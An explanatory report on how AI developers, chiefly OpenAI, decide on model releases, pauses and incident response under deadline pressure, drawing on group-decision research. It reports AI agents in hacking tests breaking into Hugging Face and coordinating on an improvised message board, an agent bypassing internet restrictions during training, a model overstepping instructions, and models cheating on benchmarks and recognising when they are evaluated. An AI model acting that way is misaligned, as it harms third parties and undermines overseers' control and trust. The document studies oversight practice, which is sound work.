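# How time pressure and narrow consultation shape release and incident-response decisions at AI developers

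## How AI developers decide to release, pause or respond

Companies that build large AI models have to decide when to release a model to outside users, when to suspend work on it, and how to respond when a system misbehaves. Some of these decisions follow months of testing, while others are made by whoever is on duty when an alert comes in. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, flagged suspicious activity during a test of AI agents' hacking skills. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's later technical report. About two weeks later, agents in such tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October, because the model had overstepped its instructions in internal tests. The company's developer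 conference was to open the next day, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

### Three kinds of decision

A release decision is the choice to make a model or an update available outside the company, to everyone or to selected users. Developers publish rules for these decisions, called safety frameworks, that state which capabilities require which safeguards and who approves a release. OpenAI has two such frameworks, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). It wrote the second to meet Californian and European law.

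Under these rules, staff first run automated tests as proxies for dangerous abilities, such as finding unknown security flaws. If a model scores above a preset threshold, it may go through slower evaluation, in which human experts try to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming), specialists give opinions and outside organisations sometimes run their own tests. Staff then write up what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. At launch, the developer publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

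In practice, a release is a series of smaller decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off computer environments, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves up a stage. External deployment is also gradual. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the withheld model, went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days and the strongest cybersecurity functions reserved for a small group of testers.

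A pause decision suspends current work or delays a planned launch. Someone has to judge that a finding is serious enough, decide which activities stop, set a condition for restarting, and later check that the company has met it. Pauses vary widely in scope. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. It paused only the internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements and slowed the rest of the development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company may also pause without setting a restart condition. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) a week before its planned launch in July 2025, he wrote that he did not know how long the extra tests would take, as quoted in PhoneArena's *ChatGPT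 creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025).

Incident response begins with a sign that something has happened or may be happening, which can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then triage the alert, making a first judgement of how serious it is and who must handle it. After that they investigate the cause and extent, contain the damage, repair the underlying fault and work out whether the law requires them to tell an authority. Triage deserves the most attention because it involves the fewest people and the least time, and it determines whether anyone else hears about the alert.

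AI developers have less time to decide on a pause than on a release, and less still to respond to an incident. Work towards a release can run for months alongside training. Even the late slowdown of Astra left almost four weeks, from 7 August to 3 September, for further testing and safeguards. Decisions to pause take days. An agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September 2026, and by 25 September the company had widened the stop from that run to nearly all work with tools on its most capable models. In an incident, OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within half an hour that the alert is false.

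### The people involved

Product leaders plan what the company will launch and when, and they answer to customers waiting for it. Safety teams measure what a model can do and build safeguards around it, while security teams protect the company's systems, increasingly from its own models. On-call responders are the members of these teams who are on duty. They see an alert first, often knowing little about what colleagues noticed in the weeks before.

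Outside research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour. They have traditionally received a model for a limited period before release, called the evaluation window. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to place "embedded assessors" inside the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the terms for Apollo Research give a six-person team four months with selected models, training data and monitoring records. The team may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or the team can establish it independently.

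Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Outsiders can use test results to check a conclusion, but without access to employees and internal messages they will have trouble finding out whether anyone inside the company disagreed with it.

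At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision, which includes accepting any remaining risk. They answer to the board of directors, which has a Safety and Security Committee that Altman left in September 2024. From then on, the committee could delay a launch until its concerns were settled, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. The later *Preparedness Framework* describes the arrangement slightly differently, saying that the committee has "visibility" into the process and can demand reports, and that the board may reverse a decision. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the committee would also oversee the review of the Hugging Face breach. Other developers' rules may differ.

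### Having a say and being told

A review can be advisory or binding. The decision-maker may overrule the recommendation of an advisory review but may not go ahead without the approval of a binding one.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has an advisory role. The *Preparedness Framework* says explicitly that leadership can decide without the group's participation, since the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but OpenAI's incident report of the same month still describes the group as making recommendations.

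OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists a "blocking" alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as its makers intend, which it has to pass before employees may work with it. Other rules can be less binding than they look. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but this prohibition depends on someone judging that the risk is too high. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

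Being consulted also differs from being informed. People are consulted when someone asks for their view while it can still change the decision, and informed when someone tells them what is planned or done. OpenAI employees who request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation are informed. Outside experts may be consulted, but only if the company chooses, since both frameworks use the word "may". OpenAI's leaders have to brief the board's committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*. The committee's members may be consulted or only informed, depending on when the briefing happens and what they get to see.

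The people consulted about a decision are not always the ones with power over it. The advisory group is normally consulted but cannot block anything, while the board may only be informed but can reverse the result. The value of that power depends on whether the decision can be undone. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although it cannot undo what users have already done with it. It cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a board that learns of such a release afterwards effectively cannot reverse it.

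### Does haste make the decisions worse?

One explanation for bad decisions is that a deadline shortens testing and leads the people in charge to consult fewer colleagues. They would then miss facts that somebody in the company already knows, and make a worse decision than if they had known them.

Each link is an empirical claim that may not hold. A company can meet a deadline by adding testers. The few people it consults may be the ones who know most. A chief executive may hear every objection and go ahead anyway, in which case wider consultation would not have changed the decision.

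The weeks before the Hugging Face breach show that known information can fail to reach decision-makers for reasons other than time pressure. On 27 June, responders linked the suspicious activity to an improvised message board where AI agents were trading information. By OpenAI's own account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or what the agents' communication signified when the company repaired the affected system on 5 and 6 July. In its diagnosis, OpenAI stresses behaviour that did not fit the usual safety or security categories and a need for clearer ownership, rather than deadlines.

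The opposing view is that fast decisions by small groups are often right. Delay has drawbacks, some of which affect safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days before the release, presents wider access to the model's cybersecurity functions as a way to expand defensive use, and defenders cannot use a tool that is still under review. Precautions can be expensive even when they don't delay a release. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. During an incident, consultation takes time that could be spent containing the harm. Small groups also make responsibility clear. When one named person holds the decision right, the recognised authority to make a particular decision, nobody can assume that a colleague is handling it.

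OpenAI's incident on 20 September gives this view some support. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), monitoring flagged the agent's behaviour after about 15 minutes, but the training run failed to stop automatically and staff were unsure whether it should have. After a reviewer acknowledged the alert, about two and a half hours passed before the run was stopped manually. Consulting more people would probably have added to the confusion, but a clear rule about who stops a run, and when, might have prevented most of that delay.

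The case for deciding quickly is much stronger for stopping a test than for continuing it or releasing a model. An engineer who may stop a test without asking anybody decides alone and in a hurry, but stopping it by mistake usually wastes only some computing time. Letting the test continue after equally little time and consultation may harm other people if the engineer is wrong.

### What would count as a better decision

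Better decisions would mean fewer harmful releases and missed alarms, without so many needless delays and false alarms that the losses outweigh the gains. In a simple model of this trade-off, let *p* be the probability that an alert is genuine, *H* the harm that stopping would prevent if it is, and *D* the loss from stopping, which the company bears whether or not the alert is genuine. Stopping is worthwhile when *pH* > *D*, or *p* > *D*/*H*. If the harm would be a hundred times the loss from a pause, pausing is justified when the chance of a real problem is above one per cent. Consultation is useful insofar as it improves the estimate of *p*, but this benefit must be weighed against any harm that builds up while people confer. The same reasoning applies to releases, with *D* as the loss from delaying the model's benefits.

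Nobody can estimate these numbers with much confidence, especially *H*, but *D* is not zero. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to "laziness" on difficult tasks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Customers therefore lost something when the company withheld the model. The decision model also shows why a bad result does not prove a bad decision. Someone who ignores an alert with a one-in-a-million chance of being genuine may just be unlucky if it turns out to be real. It is fairer to judge a decision by what the people making it knew, or could have learned by asking in the time they had.

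### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders can seldom apply that test, because cases usually become public only after something goes wrong. The alert of 27 June came to light through an investigation that followed a breach. The victim, Hugging Face, disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, according to the timeline in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many other alerts its on-call staff set aside that summer, rightly or wrongly. A hurried release that causes no trouble is also unlikely to be reported. A collection of known cases will therefore make quick decisions by small groups look worse than they are, by an amount that no one can calculate.

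Pauses are difficult to assess, partly because there are few of them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the August slowdown may have been the first public example of a leading developer holding up a model specifically over cyber concerns. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a pause was needed, because any harm it prevented never occurred.

Most of the detailed accounts come from the companies whose decisions are in question. OpenAI's incident report is long and in places self-critical, but the commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises it, with some justification, for including essentially none of the employees' reasoning. For example, the report does not explain why the on-call staff advised against stopping the test. Independent investigators filled only part of the gap. According to their summary, reposted as beSpacific's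 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. They concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, after the decision of 27 June.

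## Where release deadlines come from and how they shorten testing

AI developers choose their own release dates, whereas drug reviewers work towards official target dates. The developers are under pressure from rivals, customers, investors and their own schedules. They sometimes set the date before testing has begun, so testers get whatever time is left before release.

### What sets the date

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that people involved in OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the company was hurrying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Deadlines that depend on rivals' launches are hard to plan for because outsiders don't know when those launches will happen. A developer that wants to be first has to guess the date, and guessing too early carries less commercial risk than guessing too late.

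Releases are also more frequent than they used to be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* attributes this to advances in reasoning, which can give a model new abilities with less training than earlier methods needed. If a testing team grows more slowly than the number of releases, each release gets less of the team's time.

Outsiders know the date of an announced event and will notice if a company misses it. A company can still resist that pressure, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its developer conference.

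Revenue and funding are harder to connect to a particular launch date. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned that May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and no court has tested the allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI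 Agent Attacks*. It is reasonable to infer that money sets deadlines, but neither the former employees' remarks nor Bonta's statement ties a launch date to a funding round or a sales target.

Testing also has to be scheduled, because human evaluators must be booked in advance and large automated tests need computing power that other teams want. If the model arrives late, the evaluators' booked time may run out before they finish.

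Even a safety policy can create a deadline. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to require new tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that one round finished three days late because staff were still improving their elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation", so the developer itself recognizes that a testing deadline can make the tests worse.

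### The launch of GPT-4o

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply the original version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The Washington Post reconstructed the events in a July article, which the Sun Journal reprinted.

A representative of the preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, realised in April that time would be tight. He agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests for a few weeks and had evaluators standing by in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.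 Before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a party to celebrate the product. Testers then compressed the evaluations into a week, despite complaints from staff.

Both sides accept that the tests took one week, but they disagree about whether that was enough. "We basically failed at the process," said one of three people who spoke anonymously about the pressure to meet the date. The preparedness representative, who also spoke anonymously, said the week was sufficient but "squeezed", and that this was "just not the best way to do it". Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company had not cut corners and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

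The fallback plan was a sensible precaution. If a test had gone badly, OpenAI could still have launched with a weaker product, so leaders would have had less reason to ignore the result. But the plan could only help with problems that testers found within the week and that the advisory group understood in the time left.

Nobody quoted in the article said that GPT-4o had failed a test or was too dangerous to release, and employees had expected it to pass. The case shows a weak process, but it does not show that a longer one would have led to a different decision. Outsiders could not judge this at the time, because OpenAI did not publish the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) until 8 August, nearly three months after the launch.

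### The evaluation windows on record

After GPT-4o, Held said that OpenAI had committed to giving the process more time. The preparedness representative summed up the team's reaction as "Let's not do it again."

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had been getting just days to evaluate OpenAI's latest models. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to the summary *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, some testers had less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one current tester called the change "reckless".

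METR said something similar under its own name about its evaluation of two new OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. It tested them "in a relatively short time" and used only simple software for letting them act as agents, as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. Its remark deserves extra weight because it had a reason to keep quiet. Developers give outside testers access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side", as Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, put it in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

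The same Axios article, from July 2026, reported that some testers were getting far less time before releases, in some cases days instead of weeks.

OpenAI first warned about GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after further evaluations, it concluded in a second post that the model met the critical threshold. The 25 days between the posts do not include the tests before the first announcement.

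| Kind of figure | Model | Time on record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | GPT-4o (May 2024) | One week for the preparedness tests | OpenAI representative, in the Sun Journal |
| Company | GPT-6 Astra (August–September 2026) | 25 days between first warning and "critical" rating | OpenAI |
| Named outside tester | o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | "Relatively short", with no number of days | METR, in TechCrunch |
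| Press report | GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | Financial Times, in The Decoder |
| Anonymous accounts | o3 (April 2025) | Days; less than a week for some testers | Financial Times, in City AM |
| Anonymous accounts | Models of mid-2026 | Days instead of weeks, for some testers | Axios |

The fall in testing time from six months to a few days is probably less steep than it looks. The GPT-4 figure seems to cover the whole testing period, while the GPT-4o figure covers one set of tests and the o3 figure covers the time particular testers had with the model. OpenAI's own staff may have worked on o3 for longer. Still, the accounts from 2025 and 2026 come from different people, and all describe less testing time than before.

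### What a short window removes

A person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Suppose that a problem takes testers 60 days to find on average, and that their chance of finding it is the same each day until they do. The chance of finding it within *T* days is then 1 − e^(−*T*/60), which is about 11% for one week and 95% for six months. To reach 95% in a week, the company would need about 26 times as many testers, all as productive as the first ones. The 60 days come from one person's recollection, so these percentages are only illustrative. Still, adding staff can probably make up for a slightly shorter testing period much more easily than for a drastically shorter one.

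New test results can also suddenly change a risk assessment. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra overnight, based on tests from "the past few days". If the company had planned a release for the start of August, it might have gone ahead with a lower risk rating.

A short window also leaves less time for repeat runs. Models can behave differently each time, so rare failures are easy to miss. If a model misbehaves in one run in a hundred, a tester has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong in 50 runs, and about a 5% chance in 300. Outside testers may not manage 300 runs of a long task in a few days. According to Axios, they often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits how much they can use it.

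The tests that take the most preparation are the most likely to be dropped. To learn what a determined attacker could do, testers may need to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on specialised data. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done such tests only on older, less capable models. The Decoder adds that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model, mentions a biological task that GPT-4o could solve after fine-tuning but gives no such results for newer models. Leaving out these tests biases the results towards underestimating a model, because testers miss abilities that appear only after fine-tuning. OpenAI's framework accordingly treats any one-time capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

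Finally, developers save time by testing a checkpoint, a version of the model from before the end of training. Evaluators can then work while training continues, but they do not test exactly what users will receive. METR's evaluation of o1, an earlier OpenAI model, used a checkpoint. A former technical employee told the Financial Times that the practice was bad, while OpenAI said that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI may be right, but its claim needs testing. Repeating a sample of the important tests on the final version would show whether the earlier results still hold, and would take less time than repeating them all.

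### The developers' reply

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, thanks partly to automated tests. This claim has some merit, because automated tests can run many times without a person watching and make different models easier to compare. Six months of testing by hand could include a lot of waiting and repetition.

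OpenAI's framework treats automated tests as only proxies and uses slower expert evaluations, called "deep dives", to check them. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for a deep dive, but the framework's rules on measuring capabilities set no minimum number of days for any test. A tight launch date therefore leaves less time to check whether the automated results are reliable.

The proxies are also getting worse at distinguishing one model from another. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that there was "a crisis in benchmarking". If every model scores 95%, he said, companies may be training on the test. Chan added that models increasingly cheat and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them. Repeating a test does not help if the model behaves differently during tests.

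The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows the risk of using automation to save time. The three outside investigators had so much material to read in their six days at OpenAI that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An investigation is more open-ended than a standard capability test, so the comparison is imperfect, but it does show that automation is weakest at judging unfamiliar behaviour.

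Developers can also keep monitoring a model after release. OpenAI promises in its framework to review safeguards if it finds evidence that they are not working. Monitoring can reveal uses that no tester thought of, but somebody has to encounter the problem first, as users did with the overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. It works well for faults that a company can notice and correct in time, but poorly for the severe harms the framework exists to prevent, which are immediate or beyond remedy under the framework's definition.

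The best defence of short pre-release windows is that the days before a release are no longer the most important time to test. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued in July 2026 that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, would already do harm during training or internal tests. METR had also said, in its remarks on o3, that testing before deployment is not enough by itself. If outsiders can study a model throughout its development, a short final check may be enough.

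OpenAI has taken some steps toward giving outside testers earlier access. In *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, Constantin (2026) reported the plan in September but noted that the company had named no partners and set no terms of access. The November agreements named the partners and set the terms. However, Mother Jones found a footnote in OpenAI's announcement stating that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. Until the assessors publish results, nobody can say whether this earlier access makes up for the time that testers have lost before releases.

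### Competition in the written rules

Competition also affects the safeguards a developer's rules require. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a section on "marginal risk", the risk that a release adds to what already exists. It covers cases where another developer releases a model with high or critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

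Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the shorter wording in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "we may adjust our requirements". The conditions attached to the clause make it narrower than that wording suggests, but they are weaker than they look. The requirement to be more protective than a rival demands very little if the rival has almost no safeguards. The main restraint is the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. A rival's careless release makes that condition easier to meet, because a second dangerous model adds less risk when people can already use the first. If every developer reasons this way, safeguards across the industry could fall step by step, with only a small increase in risk each time.

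Rivals' behaviour can also influence ordinary release decisions under the framework. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework requires OpenAI to tell the public about a formal adjustment, but not about this routine judgement. Neither provision mentions testing time, but both can affect the schedule, because safeguards that a company no longer needs can't delay a launch. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it.

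PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original safety policy, which said that the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if development outran its safety procedures. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

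In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that "we remain free to take measures such as pausing" development even where the policy does not require it. The company would have had this freedom without writing it down. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the old policy, the company had to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

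How firm that duty had been is disputed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change within Anthropic, pointed out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. A commenter on the post at LessWrong replied that a promise to pause unless the policy changes is very different from a promise that depends on what rivals do. The commenter seems right about the difference, because a rule that a company can revise still constrains it in the meantime. Employees who are behind schedule can point to the rule, and leaders who want to go ahead have to change it in public and explain why. Without the rule, the employees have to win the argument again before each launch.

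The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators. Yet several companies held models back in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few organisations, and Google at first offered Gemini 4 Argon only to selected cybersecurity workers, according to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026). Competition evidently did not prevent these decisions, but all of them restricted access to a finished model, which is a smaller sacrifice for a developer than halting the training of the next one.

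## What a deadline does to a group's judgement

A deadline can shorten both the tests and the discussion of their results. When people meet to decide on a release or an alert, each usually knows something the others don't. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how well groups combine such knowledge, and some have studied what happens when groups hurry.

### The hidden profile

A hidden profile is a problem that a group can solve correctly only by pooling facts that its members hold separately. Suppose three colleagues must decide whether to launch a product or delay it. There are four reasons to launch and seven to delay, all equally strong. Everyone knows the four reasons to launch, but only one of the reasons to delay is known to all three. The other six are split among them.

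| | Ana | Ben | Carla | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons to launch | L1, L2, L3, L4 | L1, L2, L3, L4 | L1, L2, L3, L4 | 4 |
| Reasons to delay | D1, D2, D3 | D1, D4, D5 | D1, D6, D7 | 7 |

Three colleagues are deciding whether to launch. Each sees four reasons to launch and three to delay, so they all arrive in favour of launching. If they told each other everything they knew, they would choose to delay. The numbers come from an example by Stasser and Titus, who argued in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985) that groups rarely talk for long enough, or evenly enough, to share everything.

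Probability explains part of this. Suppose each colleague mentions each fact they know with probability *p*, independently of the others. A fact that one person knows then comes up with probability *p*, and a fact that all three know comes up with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³. If *p* is 0.3, these probabilities are 30% and about 66%. The colleagues will then hear an average of 2.6 reasons to launch and 2.5 reasons to delay, so the discussion seems to confirm what they already thought. On average, they hear more reasons to delay than to launch only when *p* is above about 0.38. At 0.8, they hear an average of 4.0 reasons to launch and 5.8 to delay. A deadline that cuts the discussion short lowers *p*, so it can change the group's decision even if everybody is honest and nobody is stubborn.

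Real people also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, which makes things worse. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* points out that they repeat shared facts more often than unshared ones. Listeners may then give a fact more weight because they have heard it several times, although repetition adds no evidence.

Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, and B and C had four each. When every member read everything, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. In 38 other groups, each member read only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones. The members of each group still had all the information between them, and the experimenters had warned them that their descriptions might differ, but only 18% of these groups chose A. In the condition that favoured B most strongly,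 discussion increased individual support for B from 61% to 75%.

"Best" depended on what other students had said they wanted in a president, so it was arguably a matter of taste. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes instead gave each characteristic a score and paid participants for finding the best candidate. Their groups still did worse than they would have by guessing.

A meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) found that groups mentioned far more of the facts all members had than of the facts only some had, a difference of about two standard deviations. These groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. According to the same summary, larger groups talk for longer but spend more of that time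 on shared information, and do not necessarily decide better. Inviting more people to a meeting is therefore a weak remedy by itself.

Experiments suggest that almost half of groups would fail even if members shared every relevant fact, because people judge new information by whether it fits the choice they have already made. The scattered warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach posed a somewhat similar problem, because someone would still have had to believe them once they were put together.

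### What happens when groups hurry

*Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution* (Bowman, 2002) tested 118 groups of three students, who had to choose between two invented cholesterol drugs. Before the discussion, 87% of the students preferred the worse drug. Groups that chose correctly could enter a draw for money, but half the groups also had to be among the fastest to choose correctly. These groups talked for less than four minutes on average, compared with about twelve for the others. Bowman also varied what people had in front of them while they talked.

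| Information during the discussion | Correct when hurried | Correct when unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| From memory only | 19% | 20% |
| Fact sheets | 23% | 45% |
| Fact sheets with each person's unique facts underlined | 43% | 71% |

Overall, about 27% of the hurried groups and 45% of the unhurried ones chose the better drug. The difference is statistically significant for all groups combined but not within any single row, so the individual percentages are rough. Still, hurried groups with underlined sheets did about as well as unhurried groups with ordinary ones, so knowing who knows what may help about as much as several extra minutes of talk. Extra time did not help groups that had to rely on memory, presumably because they had already forgotten the facts they needed.

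Bowman had expected the opposite result. An earlier experiment by Kelly and Karau (1999), with the same kind of task, had found that time pressure hurt groups with a mild preference for the wrong drug but seemed to help those with a strong one, though the second effect only approached statistical significance. Kelly and Karau had asked the hurried groups to imagine reporting to a company president, which may have made them more careful. Karau's doctoral research, in *Group interaction and group decision-making*, had found the reverse pattern, in which time pressure led to worse decisions only when members strongly agreed on the wrong option at the start.

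Karau and Kelly argue that such results are mixed because time pressure narrows attention to whatever stands out. Hurrying may therefore help when the important facts stand out, but it does harm when they don't. This is plausible but hard to test, because the theory does not specify in advance which facts will stand out. Bowman acknowledges that the theory can account for both Kelly and Karau's findings and the contrary ones in his own thesis.

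Some studies find that time pressure has no effect. Among those that Bowman reviews, mock juries with different time limits followed similar decision processes, and product development teams under time pressure did not make worse products. People who sat during a meeting talked longer than people who stood, but did not make better decisions. The review *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* (2012) nevertheless concludes that time pressure generally impairs group performance because it limits people's capacity for thought. That conclusion seems fair, as long as one does not expect every extra hour to improve a decision.

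### Pressure on the person who disagrees

Haste also affects how people treat a colleague who objects. Kruglanski and Webster (1991) studied groups of Israeli scouts choosing a place for a camp. In each group, someone working with the experimenters argued for an unpopular site. The scouts rejected that person more strongly when the objection came close to the deadline than when it came early. Loud noise had a similar effect in another experiment of theirs. This suggests that the cause is a general wish to be finished, which Kruglanski calls the need for closure. The University of Maryland's *The Need for Closure* describes groups in this state as more autocratic and less tolerant of deviating opinions.

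This matters for release decisions because serious objections often come late. Testers can't object to a result until they have it, so if the tests finish the day before a launch, any evidence for delaying it also arrives that day. However, the experiment measured how the scouts felt about the dissenter, not whether they chose a worse camp.

Pressure is also part of the best-known theory of group failure, "groupthink", which the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1972 to explain foreign-policy disasters such as the American invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. Janis argued that a close-knit group starts to protect its unity when it is under stress, cut off from outsiders and led by someone with a clear preference. Members keep their doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who speaks up. They then consider too few options and make no plans for failure.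 In later versions of the theory, time pressure is a central cause.

Janis already knew how his cases had ended when he looked for these symptoms, and he drew most of the theory from a handful of famous failures. When Tetlock and colleagues (1992) tested the model against a set of historical decisions, poor procedures predicted groupthink, but close-knit groups and stressful circumstances did not. Experiments have also given little consistent support to the idea that cohesion is the main cause. Tindale, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Good and bad group performance*, argue that the same processes produce both good and bad results. Quick agreement saves time when the majority is right, which it often is. The symptoms of groupthink are still worth looking for in a meeting, but finding them does not prove that the group reached the wrong conclusion, or that a deadline caused it.

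### Experts who decide quickly

Some people decide well in seconds. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult fires. The commanders seldom compared options. They recognised a situation as similar to ones they had seen, thought of an action that usually worked, and imagined what would happen if they tried it. If they saw a problem, they changed the plan or considered the next one that came to mind. They were drawing on years of practice, though an outsider might have thought they had consulted nobody and considered nothing.

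In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, set out two conditions for trusting such intuition. The situation must be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and people must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide because people can feel equally sure when neither condition holds.

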